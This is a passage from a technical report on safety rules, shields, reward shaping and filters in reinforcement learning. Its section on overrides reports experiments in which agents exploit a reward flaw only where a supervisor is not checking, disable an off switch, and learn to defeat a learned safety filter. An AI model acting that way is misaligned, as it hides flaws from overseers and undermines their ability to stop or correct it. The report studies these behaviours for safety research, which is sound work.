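Here ξ sets the strength of the heuristic. The bonus is not used in the Q-value update, and it is just large enough to rank the recommended action first. If three actions have Q-values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the heuristic recommends the first, a bonus of 0.21 raises that action's value to 1.21.

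In a deterministic environment, the Q-values provably still converge as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Epsilon-greedy exploration meets this condition, so the heuristic does not have to fade for them to converge. But if the program recalculates the bonus at every step and keeps ξ at 1, the agent always takes the recommended action except when it explores at random. It could have perfect Q-values and still follow a bad heuristic indefinitely.

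Lowering ξ solves this problem, and it weakens the heuristic first where the evidence against it is strongest. With ξ = 0.9, the recommended action in the example reaches only 1.189, so the agent already prefers the third action at 1.2. The heuristic then decides only between actions with nearly equal Q-values. An override with P = 0.9 would still replace the agent's choice nine times out of ten, however bad the recommended action had proved.

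Bianchi and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a heuristic can cost at a single decision, measured in the agent's own estimates:

ξ·[(highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ) + margin]

The margin is the small amount by which the bonus puts the recommended action ahead, 0.01 in the example. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every possible return lies between 0 and 100. At full strength, the limit on the loss per decision is slightly above 100, so it rules out nothing. The guarantee is useful only when the heuristic is weak. With ξ = 0.01, the loss per decision is at most about 1.

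### Guidance through the reward

Designers can also put their knowledge into the rewards. In potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is. The agent then learns from the modified reward

r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The additions cancel out along any route, as the three-by-three grid shows. If the potential is −3 times the number of moves to the goal, or 0 wherever an episode ends, each move towards the goal gains 3 extra points and each move away loses 3. The start has a potential of −12, so the safe route gains 12 extra points. The route into the trap also gains 12, with 3 for moving up and 9 for stepping right. Every completed route gains the same amount, so the best route stays the same. A plain bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, with no deduction for moving away, would reward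 the agent for going up and down for ever, since each round trip loses 2 points and gains 3.

Shaping can therefore be permanent even if the potentials are badly wrong, because it does not change which policy is best. It can still slow learning. Grześ (2010), in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, derived potentials from symbolic plans and tested both correct and incorrect plans. In a separate test on a random-walk task with γ = 0.95, learning with negative potentials did not converge. This is probably because, when γ is below 1, a step that leaves the state unchanged earns a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)·Φ(s). With a potential of −12, this is a bonus of 0.6 for standing still. These bonuses do not change the ranking of policies, but they give an agent that has not yet found the goal little reason to look for it.

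Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a guess about the value of states to shorten the agent's planning horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead it has to look. Their heuristic h(s) estimates the best possible return from state s. The agent learns from a modified reward and a smaller discount factor:

reward: r + (1 − κ)·γ·h(s′)
discount factor: κ·γ

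The paper writes κ as λ, but this report uses λ for the decay rate. With κ = 1, the agent faces the original problem. With κ = 0, it considers only the immediate reward and the heuristic value of the next state. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, and κ = 0.9 reduces this to about nine. A problem with a shorter horizon takes less experience to solve, but if the heuristic is misleading, the solution may be a poor policy for the original problem.

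They prove that a policy's shortfall from the best possible return is the sum of two parts. Regret comes from solving the simplified problem imperfectly, and bias comes from having simplified it. If the heuristic is wrong by at most e in any state, the bias is at most

e·(1 − κγ)²/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, this is about 119e for κ = 0.9 and 10,000e for κ = 0, so a short horizon can greatly magnify a small error. An error that is the same in every state does no harm, because only the differences between states affect the agent's choices. In a test on a row of ten cells, a heuristic based on the returns of a random policy led to the best policy at κ = 0.5. A heuristic based on the returns of a short-sighted policy did not, even though that policy had a higher return from the starting cell than the random one.

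Low estimates are also safer than high ones. The true returns of any existing policy, even a mediocre one, are safe in this sense. A designer could therefore let an agent follow a rule of thumb, record its returns and use them as the heuristic. During training, κ rises towards 1, which removes the bias just as a falling P removes an acceleration rule.

### Advice of unknown quality

*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that, in a class of repeated games, no algorithm can guarantee both full benefit from good advice and little loss from bad advice against every opponent that is itself learning. Full benefit means that if the advice on how to play is roughly correct, the player earns nearly as much as it could by committing to the best strategy in advance. Little loss means that even if the advice is wrong, the player has no regret,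 so over time it does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. The proof relies on an opponent that steers the player away from good actions. Most single-agent tasks contain nothing comparable, so the result does not show that fading rules must fail in those tasks.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies an agent that learns from several unreliable sources of preference labels, which state which of two behaviours is better. Pooling more labels speeds up learning if they are only slightly unreliable, but simply pooling very unreliable labels can make the loss grow in proportion to the number of episodes, as a permanent wrong rule does. The paper proposes one algorithm for both situations. Unlike hand-written rules, preference labels do not override actions, so the mathematics does not transfer directly, but the risk of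 trusting bad advice permanently is similar.

### What carries over to deep networks

The convergence results do not cover DQN. An agent cannot try every action on every possible game screen even once, and each update to a neural network also changes its estimates for other states.

Results about the environment still hold when a network replaces a table. Dominated actions remain dominated, and potential-based shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged. The limit on direct losses from a fading rule also holds, because it depends only on how often the rule interferes. With a network, however, there is no guarantee that the agent will recover from bad guidance. If a wrong rule restricts the network's early experience, the network may settle on a worse policy and keep it after the rule has gone.

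Few of the theoretical papers tested this with deep networks. Bianchi and colleagues went beyond tables, but only to simpler methods of approximating Q-values. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) built a deep version of policy reuse because the original could handle only simple tasks with discrete states and actions. However, it prevented the deep version from learning a new policy, to make the comparison with its own method fair, so the experiment could not show whether a network recovers from an unsuitable old policy.

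Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence from simulated robots, with 30 random seeds per test. Potential-based shaping made their deep learning algorithm perform worse than with the original rewards. They suggest this is because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which such algorithms are very sensitive. Their own method sped up learning in all five tasks, but only slightly in one, and in another the agent may have settled on a worse policy.

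They also found that the guidance did not always need to fade. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule kept κ almost constant at 0.95, and performance dropped when they raised κ above 0.98. In theory, only κ = 1 removes the bias completely, but in a training run of limited length, the benefit of a shorter horizon outweighed the bias. The agent did better with permanent guidance than with almost none.

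## What theory says about rules that never switch off

Partial guidance can be the best choice when a rule only saves learning time, but a rule that prevents serious harm will eventually fail unless it is fully enforced.

### Why partial enforcement fails

Suppose a program blocks each dangerous action with probability P, independently of the others, and the agent attempts n such actions. The chance that at least one gets through is

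1 − Pⁿ

With P = 0.99, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts. Raising P to 0.999 only delays the problem, because the chance still reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts. To keep it below 1% over a million attempts, P would have to be about 0.99999999.

A learning agent can easily make that many attempts, especially under RIL, where the network learns nothing about rejected actions. If P falls, a dangerous attempt is likely to get through sooner. With p₀ = 1, λ = 0.99 and one dangerous attempt per count, at least one will probably have got through by the 12th attempt, when P is still 0.89.

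Partial enforcement suits goals that the agent can still reach later. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built a shield that always stops a simulated robot from driving into walls. The shield must also bring the robot back to certain cells repeatedly, and a user can adjust how strongly it does so while the robot is running. A weak setting only delays the next visit, but a single lapse in the wall rule causes a collision.

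### Penalties for very rare disasters

Replacing the rule with a large penalty for disasters works poorly when disasters are very rare. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows why. Suppose a car is learning to overtake. A run without an accident earns between −1 and 1, a run with an accident earns −r, and accidents happen with probability p. Accidents then lower the average reward by about p·r. If p·r is much smaller than 1, reckless overtaking may raise the average reward by more than the accidents lower it. To hold p at one in a billion, r must therefore be far greater than a billion.

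Such a penalty makes the reward so noisy that it obscures everything else the agent could learn from. The variance of the reward, which measures this noise, is roughly p·r². With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, the variance is 10¹¹ and the standard deviation is about 316,000, while the reward normally lies between −1 and 1. Estimating the average reward to within about 0.1 would take about 10¹³ runs, and the first accident would occur only after a billion runs on average.

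A common way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the typical reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. A simulator could stage near-accidents more often than they happen on the road, but someone would then have to know how likely each one really is.

Their solution was to enforce safety outside the learned policy. The policy sets the car's "desires", which are its target speed, its position across the lanes and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle. A conventional planner then finds the path that best fits these desires, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted path. The planner does not need experience of accidents, but it does need good predictions of what other drivers will do. The researchers tested the method only on a merging manoeuvre, using proprietary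 software, and call the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

### Looking further than one step ahead

The planner's paths cover one second. At 16 metres per second, the speed in the researchers' example, a car braking hard needs about two seconds and 16 metres to stop. A rule that checked for collisions only within that second could approve a path that ends at full speed a metre from a wall.

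The same problem appears in a simpler setting, where a car drives along a row of cells that ends at a cliff. At each step the driver raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, and the car then moves that many cells. Suppose the car has a speed of 4 and five cells left. A rule that checks only the next step would allow the driver to choose 3, 4 or 5, because none of these takes the car over the edge on that step. But the car will eventually go over whichever speed the driver chooses. Even with the hardest braking, it moves three cells, then two, and reaches the last cell at speed 2, so it has to move at least one cell more. A car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop, which is six cells at speed 4.

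A safety rule therefore has to keep the agent out of harmful states and out of every state from which harm is unavoidable. Conventional methods of enforcing software requirements may act too late for a learning system, because they step in only when the program is about to break a requirement, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in the survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*.

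### Building a shield

A shield avoids this mistake because its designers work out in advance which states still allow a safe future. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The agent operates the valve and tries to save energy, but it does not know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The construction has four stages:

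1. The designer writes a specification of what must never happen, in a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.
2. The designer supplies a conservative model, which has to include everything the real environment might do and may include more. For the tank, the model contains the possible flow rates but nothing about energy.
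3. A program combines the specification and the model into a safety game. The agent chooses the valve setting, the environment chooses any flow that the model allows, and the agent loses if the specification is ever broken. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. The program finds the winning region, which consists of all states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. It starts with every state that does not itself break the specification, removes those from which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.

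In the cliff example at speed 4, the first pass removes the states with fewer than three cells left. The second pass removes those with three or four, and the third removes the state with five. No later pass removes the state with six cells left.

The finished shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region. Opening the tank's valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, possibly with no outflow. The level can therefore rise from 93 litres to 99, which is safe, or from 94 to 100, which the specification forbids, so the shield must block the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve can likewise lower the level by 3 litres, so an open valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. A rule that covered only the next second would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank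 could overflow within two seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given its model. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres, but the shield would still block it because its model includes faster inflows.

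Computing the tank's shield took less than a second. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state and the action, so it is infeasible for large environments. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that does the calculation while the agent is running. As a robot travels down a corridor, the program works out the risks of each choice at the next junction. This only works if the robot can safely wait when the calculation is late. The program also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so if that number is too small, the robot can end up like the car at the cliff.

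### Masking and overriding

A shield can mask unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or override an unsafe choice afterwards. Both methods keep the agent equally safe, but only masking lets the agent pick the alternative to an unsafe action.

With a mask, the agent uses its reward estimates to choose among the safe actions, but an override ignores those estimates. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, always the same one in a given situation. Beside the trap in the three-by-three grid, such a shield might send the agent down every time, although up is the better move. To address this, the researchers let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If the agent ranks every action, the result is the same as with a mask.

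Overriding works with any agent, including one that has finished training and cannot accept a mask. It also suits continuous commands such as a steering angle, where the program cannot list every safe value.

Some rules depend on the past as well as the present. For example, whether the agent may close the tank's valve depends on the water level and on when the valve last opened. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent observe the shield's internal state. Without this information, the shield would sometimes allow and sometimes block the same choice at the same water level, and the agent could not tell why. If the shield picks its substitutes at random, it must keep the probabilities constant. Otherwise the agent's environment would keep changing, and the usual convergence proofs would not apply.

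### What the program records after an override

Suppose the agent beside the trap chooses right, and the rule replaces this with up, left or down at random. The correct Q-values of those three moves are 98, 97 and 96. The program can record the event in several ways:

- It can record the executed action with its reward, as Zhang and colleagues do, which leaves the estimate for right uncorrected.
- It can record the proposed action with the reward that followed. The estimate for right then approaches 97, the average of the three substitutes, so right seems a better choice than down.
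- It can record the proposed action and deduct a penalty. If the penalty is 10 points, the estimate for right approaches 87.

It can also combine these methods and update two estimates from a single step.

When the program records the proposed action, the rule becomes part of the environment. Choosing to step towards the trap is then harmless, and the agent has no reason to stop choosing it unless there is a penalty. If the agent learns with a table and has unlimited training, any penalty would be large enough, because the agent could avoid it by choosing the best substitute itself. Real training ends sooner, and Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on with either method.

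| What the program records | Effect on Q-learning | Effect on on-policy learning |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action and its reward | Learns the values of safe actions and nothing about the blocked one | Sarsa allows for future overrides; methods that adjust action probabilities need a correction, because the policy did not choose the action |
| Proposed action and the reward that followed | Gives the blocked action the value of its substitutes | Does the same, with no correction needed |
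| Proposed action and a penalty | Lowers the value of the blocked action | Also lowers the value of states where the policy still tends to choose that action |

The last row means that an on-policy agent may avoid the whole area around a hazard, like the Sarsa agent that takes a detour round the cliff.

Whether an agent learns on-policy or off-policy does not fully determine how it responds to overrides. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms. Sarsa's estimates reflect later overrides, while Q-learning's do not. Virtual Sarsa, an on-policy variant, updates its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if a supervisor replaced that action, and so arrives at the same values as Q-learning. Evolution strategies try out changes to the whole policy and keep those that raise the total reward, so they learn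 whatever response to overrides increases that reward.

In their main experiment, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing it honestly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 or 3 instead. Whenever the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, which cost the agent 3 points. Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs:

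- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept aborting the task.
- Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw without interference.
- Evolution strategies chose reality and earned the most, by completing the task honestly in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality.

Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the lowest reward arguably the best ones, because they made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

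Ignoring overrides is a disadvantage when the agent causes them itself. In another of their tests, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves partly random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, while agents trained with the other two algorithms avoided it. In a test with an off switch, the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents correctly left the switch alone, while the other two disabled it. The Q-learning agent would have avoided the whisky if the program had recorded the actions the agent proposed instead of the ones it executed. A designer using Q-learning should therefore record the executed action if the agent ought to ignore the interference, and the proposed action if it ought to avoid what causes it.

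The proof that Q-learning is unaffected by overrides does not cover permanent rules, because it assumes the agent carries out every action at least occasionally.

### A theorem about safety filters

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that a permanent safety filter need not make the agent perform worse, though engineers often assume it does. The theorem uses a safe set, which is the largest set of non-failure states that some policy can guarantee the agent never leaves. This set corresponds to the winning region of a shield. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in the set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

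Apart from technical conditions, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The safe set is not empty, and every training episode starts in it.
- The environment and the rewards follow the same probabilities throughout, the rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

The theorem then makes three claims:

1. The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
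2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy could achieve.

The first claim follows directly from the definition of the filter. The second holds because an environment with a fixed filter is just another environment with fixed probabilities. For the third, let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. The key step is that

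max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

The left side cannot be larger, because the filter outputs only safe actions, or smaller, because every safe action passes unchanged. Beside the trap, for example, if the filter replaces right with up, the four proposals are worth 98, 97, 96 and 98. Their maximum is 98, the same as for the three safe moves.

The third claim compares the agent with the best safe policy, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall. If the fastest route carries a slight risk of disaster, the agent can't take it. Under the theorem, that loss comes from requiring safety, not from using a filter. The theorem also covers only the end result of learning, so it doesn't guarantee how fast the agent learns.

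### The test on Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing the wall around it. They trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method for continuous control.

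They tried two filters, both using a fallback policy trained to avoid failure. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action, then up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car could come almost to a halt. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. For comparison, they trained SAC without a filter, ending the episode at each violation. They also trained constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected amount of violation. They ran each method with five random seeds.

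The rollout filter prevented every violation in both tasks. The value-based filter let some through, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. Agents trained with either filter achieved final returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered agents. In Circle, agents trained with the rollout filter also learned much faster and reached a significantly higher final return. The researchers suggest that without the filter, crashes from driving fast near the wall would waste much of the training. The filter sped up learning less in Goal, where the shortest path is often safe.

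These results agree with the theorem but cannot confirm its third claim, because nobody knows the best safe return in either task. Any safe policy was also available to the unfiltered SAC agent, so its lower return in Circle means it had not found its own best policy. The tests also gave the filters some advantages. The violation counts cover 100,000 training steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle, but leave out the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy. That is no problem in a simulator, but the designer of a physical robot would have to get the filter from somewhere else. The researchers also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations.

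### How permissive a filter has to be

Oh and colleagues say their result applies to a "sufficiently permissive" filter, and the result depends heavily on this condition. A filter that always applies the brakes would prevent every collision, and learning would still converge, but the car would never reach its goal. The third claim fails here because the filter changes even safe actions.

The proof requires a perfect filter, and neither tested filter was perfect. The rollout filter blocks an action if its fallback policy cannot stop the car in time, even if a better one could.

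The result also holds for some imperfect filters. A filter can block some safe actions without reducing the return the agent can achieve, as long as it always leaves another safe action that is at least as good. An acceleration rule can stay on permanently under the same condition. But to check this condition, the designer would have to know the values that the agent is supposed to learn.

Computing a perfect filter is usually impossible in practice. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, while the car's sensors supplied 40 readings in one task and 72 in the other. Könighofer and colleagues write in their survey that, for continuous systems in general, no algorithm can always work out the most permissive rule. So a perfect filter may exist, as the theorem assumes, even if nobody can build it. Designers often use a simpler boundary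 that they can compute quickly, even though it blocks some safe actions.

### When the model is wrong

A shield is overcautious if its model includes too many possibilities and unsafe if the model includes too few. Suppose a faulty valve lets 3 litres a second into the water tank. The shield still allows the agent to open the valve when the tank contains 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could contain 102.

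The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has a further weakness when observations contradict its model. They require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so the agent automatically wins the safety game as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. The game then enters what they call a "paradise state", where every action counts as winning. A shield that implemented this literally would stop blocking actions just when its model had proved unreliable. A real controller would need a separate response, such as shutting the valve and sounding an alarm.

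The survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes a gentler approach by Fulton and Platzer. Their agent may take actions outside the proven rules once the environment departs from the model, but it is trained to move back towards situations the model covers. The shield of Anand and colleagues can adapt to some changes while the robot is running, such as a broken motor that makes certain actions unavailable.

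If the filter is itself a neural network, the agent may learn to exploit its errors. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. Training can push an agent to exploit such errors whenever the forbidden action earns more reward than the permitted ones.

### When no safe action exists

Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy is certain to avoid failure once the agent is outside the safe set. Their definition of a perfect filter does not cover those states. The definition also requires safety under every possible outcome, however unlikely, so the safe set can be empty. If any driver might swerve at any moment, no action on a busy road is certain to be safe. Designers usually avoid this problem by assuming limits on what can happen, but the model is then wrong if an event falls outside those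 limits.

The online shield of Könighofer and colleagues uses probabilities instead. For each action, it calculates the risk of a violation within the next few steps and compares it with the lowest risk of any action. Suppose braking carries a 30% risk of a collision, swerving 35% and accelerating 80%. A fixed limit of 10% would block all three, but a limit of ten percentage points above the lowest risk allows braking and swerving. A relative limit always leaves the agent at least one action, because the lowest-risk action is always within it.

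Even small tolerated risks add up over many decisions, as they do under partial enforcement. If every decision carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 decisions is 63%.

Minimising the probability of a violation also does not help to choose an action when a violation is certain. The car with a speed of 4 and five cells left will leave the road whatever the driver does. If the row ended in a wall instead of a cliff, braking would still reduce the speed of the impact from 4 to 1. A specification that forbids every collision equally does not make the shield favour the slower one, so the designer has to rank the possible harms separately.

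## Experiments with rules in force during training

*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) comes closest to testing the schedule alone. The researchers gave two DQN agents the same safety rules, but reduced the rules' influence during training for one agent and kept it constant for the other. They compared both agents with an ordinary DQN in five games.

### The same rules on two schedules

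In the shrinking version, called guided exploration, the program applies the rules only when the agent explores, by drawing the random action from the safe ones. In full guidance, the program also checks the actions that the network picks by Q-value and replaces any unsafe one with a random safe action, so it supervises every step. Guided exploration supervises only a share ε of the steps, which falls from all of them to one in ten if ε falls from 1 to 0.1, as in the original DQN.

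Acceleration rules such as RIL's fading rules can override the network's own choices, but guided exploration never does, so the network can make an unsafe move at any time and learn from the result. In the three-by-three grid, a network that wrongly gave the highest Q-value to the step into the trap would take that step, lose 600 points and correct its estimate. With full guidance, the network would avoid the loss but would not correct its estimate.

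The researchers wrote the rules by hand in terms of direction and distance, such as "if a car is close and directly above, do not move up". In Crossroad, a game they built, the agent has to cross a road with seven moving cars, and a collision ends the game. The other four are Atari games. The agent avoids cars in Freeway, water in Frostbite, ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and bullets in Space Invaders. All three agents had the same network and settings. The table gives the highest reward each reached during 25,000 episodes of training, with a human score for comparison.

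| Game | DQN | Guided exploration | Full guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 | 4,335 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 | 6,952 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 | 1,669 |

The rules raised the reward on both schedules. Guided exploration alone achieved half of full guidance's gain in Freeway, about 60% in Space Invaders and 75% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Frostbite it scored 20 points higher than full guidance, but the difference means little because the table gives one number per agent and game and no measure of spread. Both agents also reached only about a ninth of the human score in Frostbite, where players must do more than stay out of the water.

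It is hard to tell whether full guidance taught the network more, because its scores were measured while the rules were still correcting the network, whereas under guided exploration the network made most of its own decisions once ε was low. Part of the advantage over ordinary DQN came directly from the rules. In Crossroad, both guided agents beat the ordinary DQN's performance in their first episode, before either network could have learned much.

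### Why deaths did not fall to zero

Both versions reduced deaths and collisions during training in every game, but neither eliminated them. Guided exploration never blocks unsafe actions that the network itself chooses. Full guidance applies the rules to those actions too, so its remaining deaths must come from the rules themselves.

The rules look only one step ahead. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a ghost may follow her into a corridor while another waits at the far end. Each step she takes obeys the rule until both ghosts are close, and then no move is safe. The program then picks at random from all the actions. The researchers report that deaths fell less in some games than in others, and suggest that games like Ms. Pac-Man require planning several steps ahead. In Freeway, too, the agent sometimes has no time to get out of a car's way.

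A shield avoids this problem by ruling out the corridor in advance, and so does a filter with a longer lookahead, such as the rollout filter of Oh and colleagues.

The researchers also tested whether a penalty could replace the rules. They changed Crossroad to give a reward of 1 for crossing and 0 otherwise, and gave one DQN agent an extra negative reward for each collision. That agent did no better than the guided agents or a DQN with no penalty. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because it comes from one game that ordinary DQN had failed to learn.

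### The shielding experiments

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues found that permanent safety rules could speed up learning. They compared shielded and unshielded agents in five environments. The shielded agents never violated the rules.

| Environment | What the shield enforced | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with bombs | No crashes, and no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | Faster |
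| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | Faster, but often with a suboptimal route |
| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | Faster |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | No change |
| Hot water tank | Limits on the water level and on valve changes | Faster, with the same final policy |

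The car and submarine agents used DQN, and the others kept their Q-values in a table. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the tank experiment, both Q-learning and Sarsa eventually found the best policy without a shield, so the shield only saved time.

Some of the extra speed in the grid results may come from additional Q-value updates rather than from avoiding hazards. An ordinary Q-learner updates one Q-value per step, but when the shield rejected a move, the agent updated at least two, and up to four if it had ranked three actions.

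On the larger grid, the only agent to find the shortest route ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. Agents that proposed a single action, or received a penalty for corrections, settled on a longer route. In tabular learning with unlimited training, such a penalty should not affect the final route, so these agents had probably not finished learning. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe moves never reached the highest reward, which agrees with the penalty test in Crossroad.

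A newer comparison had similar results. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that connects a program for computing shields to the standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. In MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks, shielded agents earned high rewards early with few violations, while unshielded agents kept committing violations.

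The shield allows any action whose risk is within a limit the designer chooses, so it does not guarantee zero violations. The sample code sets this limit at a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows the least risky one.

### When safe actions are also rewarding

Nikonova, Xue and Renz chose games in which the agent has to act safely to do well, and they suggest that this partly explains their results. The three-by-three grid shows how much safety can affect returns, since blocking the trap there raised a random agent's average return by about 580 points.

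Now suppose the centre is a freshly varnished floor. Stepping on it does damage that matters to the owner, but the agent loses only the usual point for a move and carries on. Without a rule, a random agent reaches the goal in 27 moves on average and gets a return of 74. A rule against entering the centre now raises the average to 28 moves and lowers the return to 73, because it keeps the agent out of a cell that was a useful way through.

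| What happens in the centre | Average return without the rule | Average return with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses 600 points and the episode ends | −508 | 73 |
| The agent loses the usual point and carries on | 74 | 73 |

The rule protects the varnish equally well in both cases, so a lower reward does not show that a safety rule has failed. The reward may simply leave out the harm. The best possible return stays at 97 here because there are equally short routes around the edge. On a larger grid, the varnish might block the only short route, and the rule would then lower the best return too.

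Seaquest probably lies between these extremes. The oxygen rule matters for survival, but it only determines when to surface, so the agent must still learn to steer, shoot and rescue divers. The same explanation fits the tests by Oh and colleagues, in which the filter sped up learning most where an unfiltered agent was likely to crash.

### Rules for heating a room

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested permanent rules meant to save time. Their agent controlled the heating and cooling of a simulated bedroom, based on a real building in Switzerland. Its reward fell with energy use and with each degree the temperature was outside a comfortable range. The rules limited heating when the room was too warm and required it when too cold, and did the reverse for cooling.

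The rules tighten gradually. Call the number of degrees outside the comfortable range x, and let the rule reach full strength at n degrees. In the simplest version, the program limits the heating power in a room that is too warm to

1 − (x/n)²

as a fraction of the maximum. At half a degree too warm, a rule with n = 1 still allows 75% power, and one with n = 0.5 turns the heating off. A smaller n thus gives the agent less freedom.

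The researchers trained the agent with TD3, an off-policy method in which an actor network chooses the action and a critic network estimates its Q-value. If the actor's command exceeds the power the rule allows, the program reduces it to the limit. Training also penalises the actor for the difference between the power commanded and the power applied. This penalty is not part of the reward, so the critic still learns the true Q-values.

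The best agents needed only 29 days of data to match two conventional industrial controllers, whereas agents without rules needed roughly 200, which is the basis for the paper's figure of six to seven times faster learning. Agents with the tightest rules learned fastest. Agents with the penalty in their reward instead of an enforced rule took two to three times as long as those with enforced rules, and with n = 0.1 they failed to learn the task.

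Learning faster did not always lead to the best final result. The next table shows the highest reward each agent reached on test data during the first 500 days' worth of training, where numbers closer to zero are better. Two agents without rules reached −2.64 and −2.75.

| Degrees until full strength (n) | Enforced rule | Penalty in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.85 | −2.58 |
| 0.5 | −2.58 | −2.44 |
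| 0.25 | −2.51 | −2.37 |
| 0.1 | −2.46 | −3.69 |

The agent with the loosest enforced rule did worse than both agents without rules. The rule's restrictions are unlikely to be the cause, since the tighter rules forbid everything it forbids and more, yet the agents with those rules got better scores. Chance is more likely, because the two agents without rules differed only in their random seeds and still scored 0.11 apart, which is about the gap between the worse of them and the agent with the loosest rule.

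The test also ended too early to show how much a permanent rule worsens control in the long run. Agents without rules eventually come close to the best possible control, but this can take far longer than 500 days of data. Over three sample days, the agent without rules used 5.03 kWh, while three agents with rules used between 5.38 and 5.54 kWh. It warmed the room in the early afternoon, whereas the others waited and then heated at high power to meet a stricter comfort limit at 8 p.m. Its comfort violations were greater than those of two of the three agents with rules. Di Natale and colleagues propose reducing the actor's penalty as training goes on, so that the agent can develop more varied policies after its early exploration.

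### Replacing, projecting and masking

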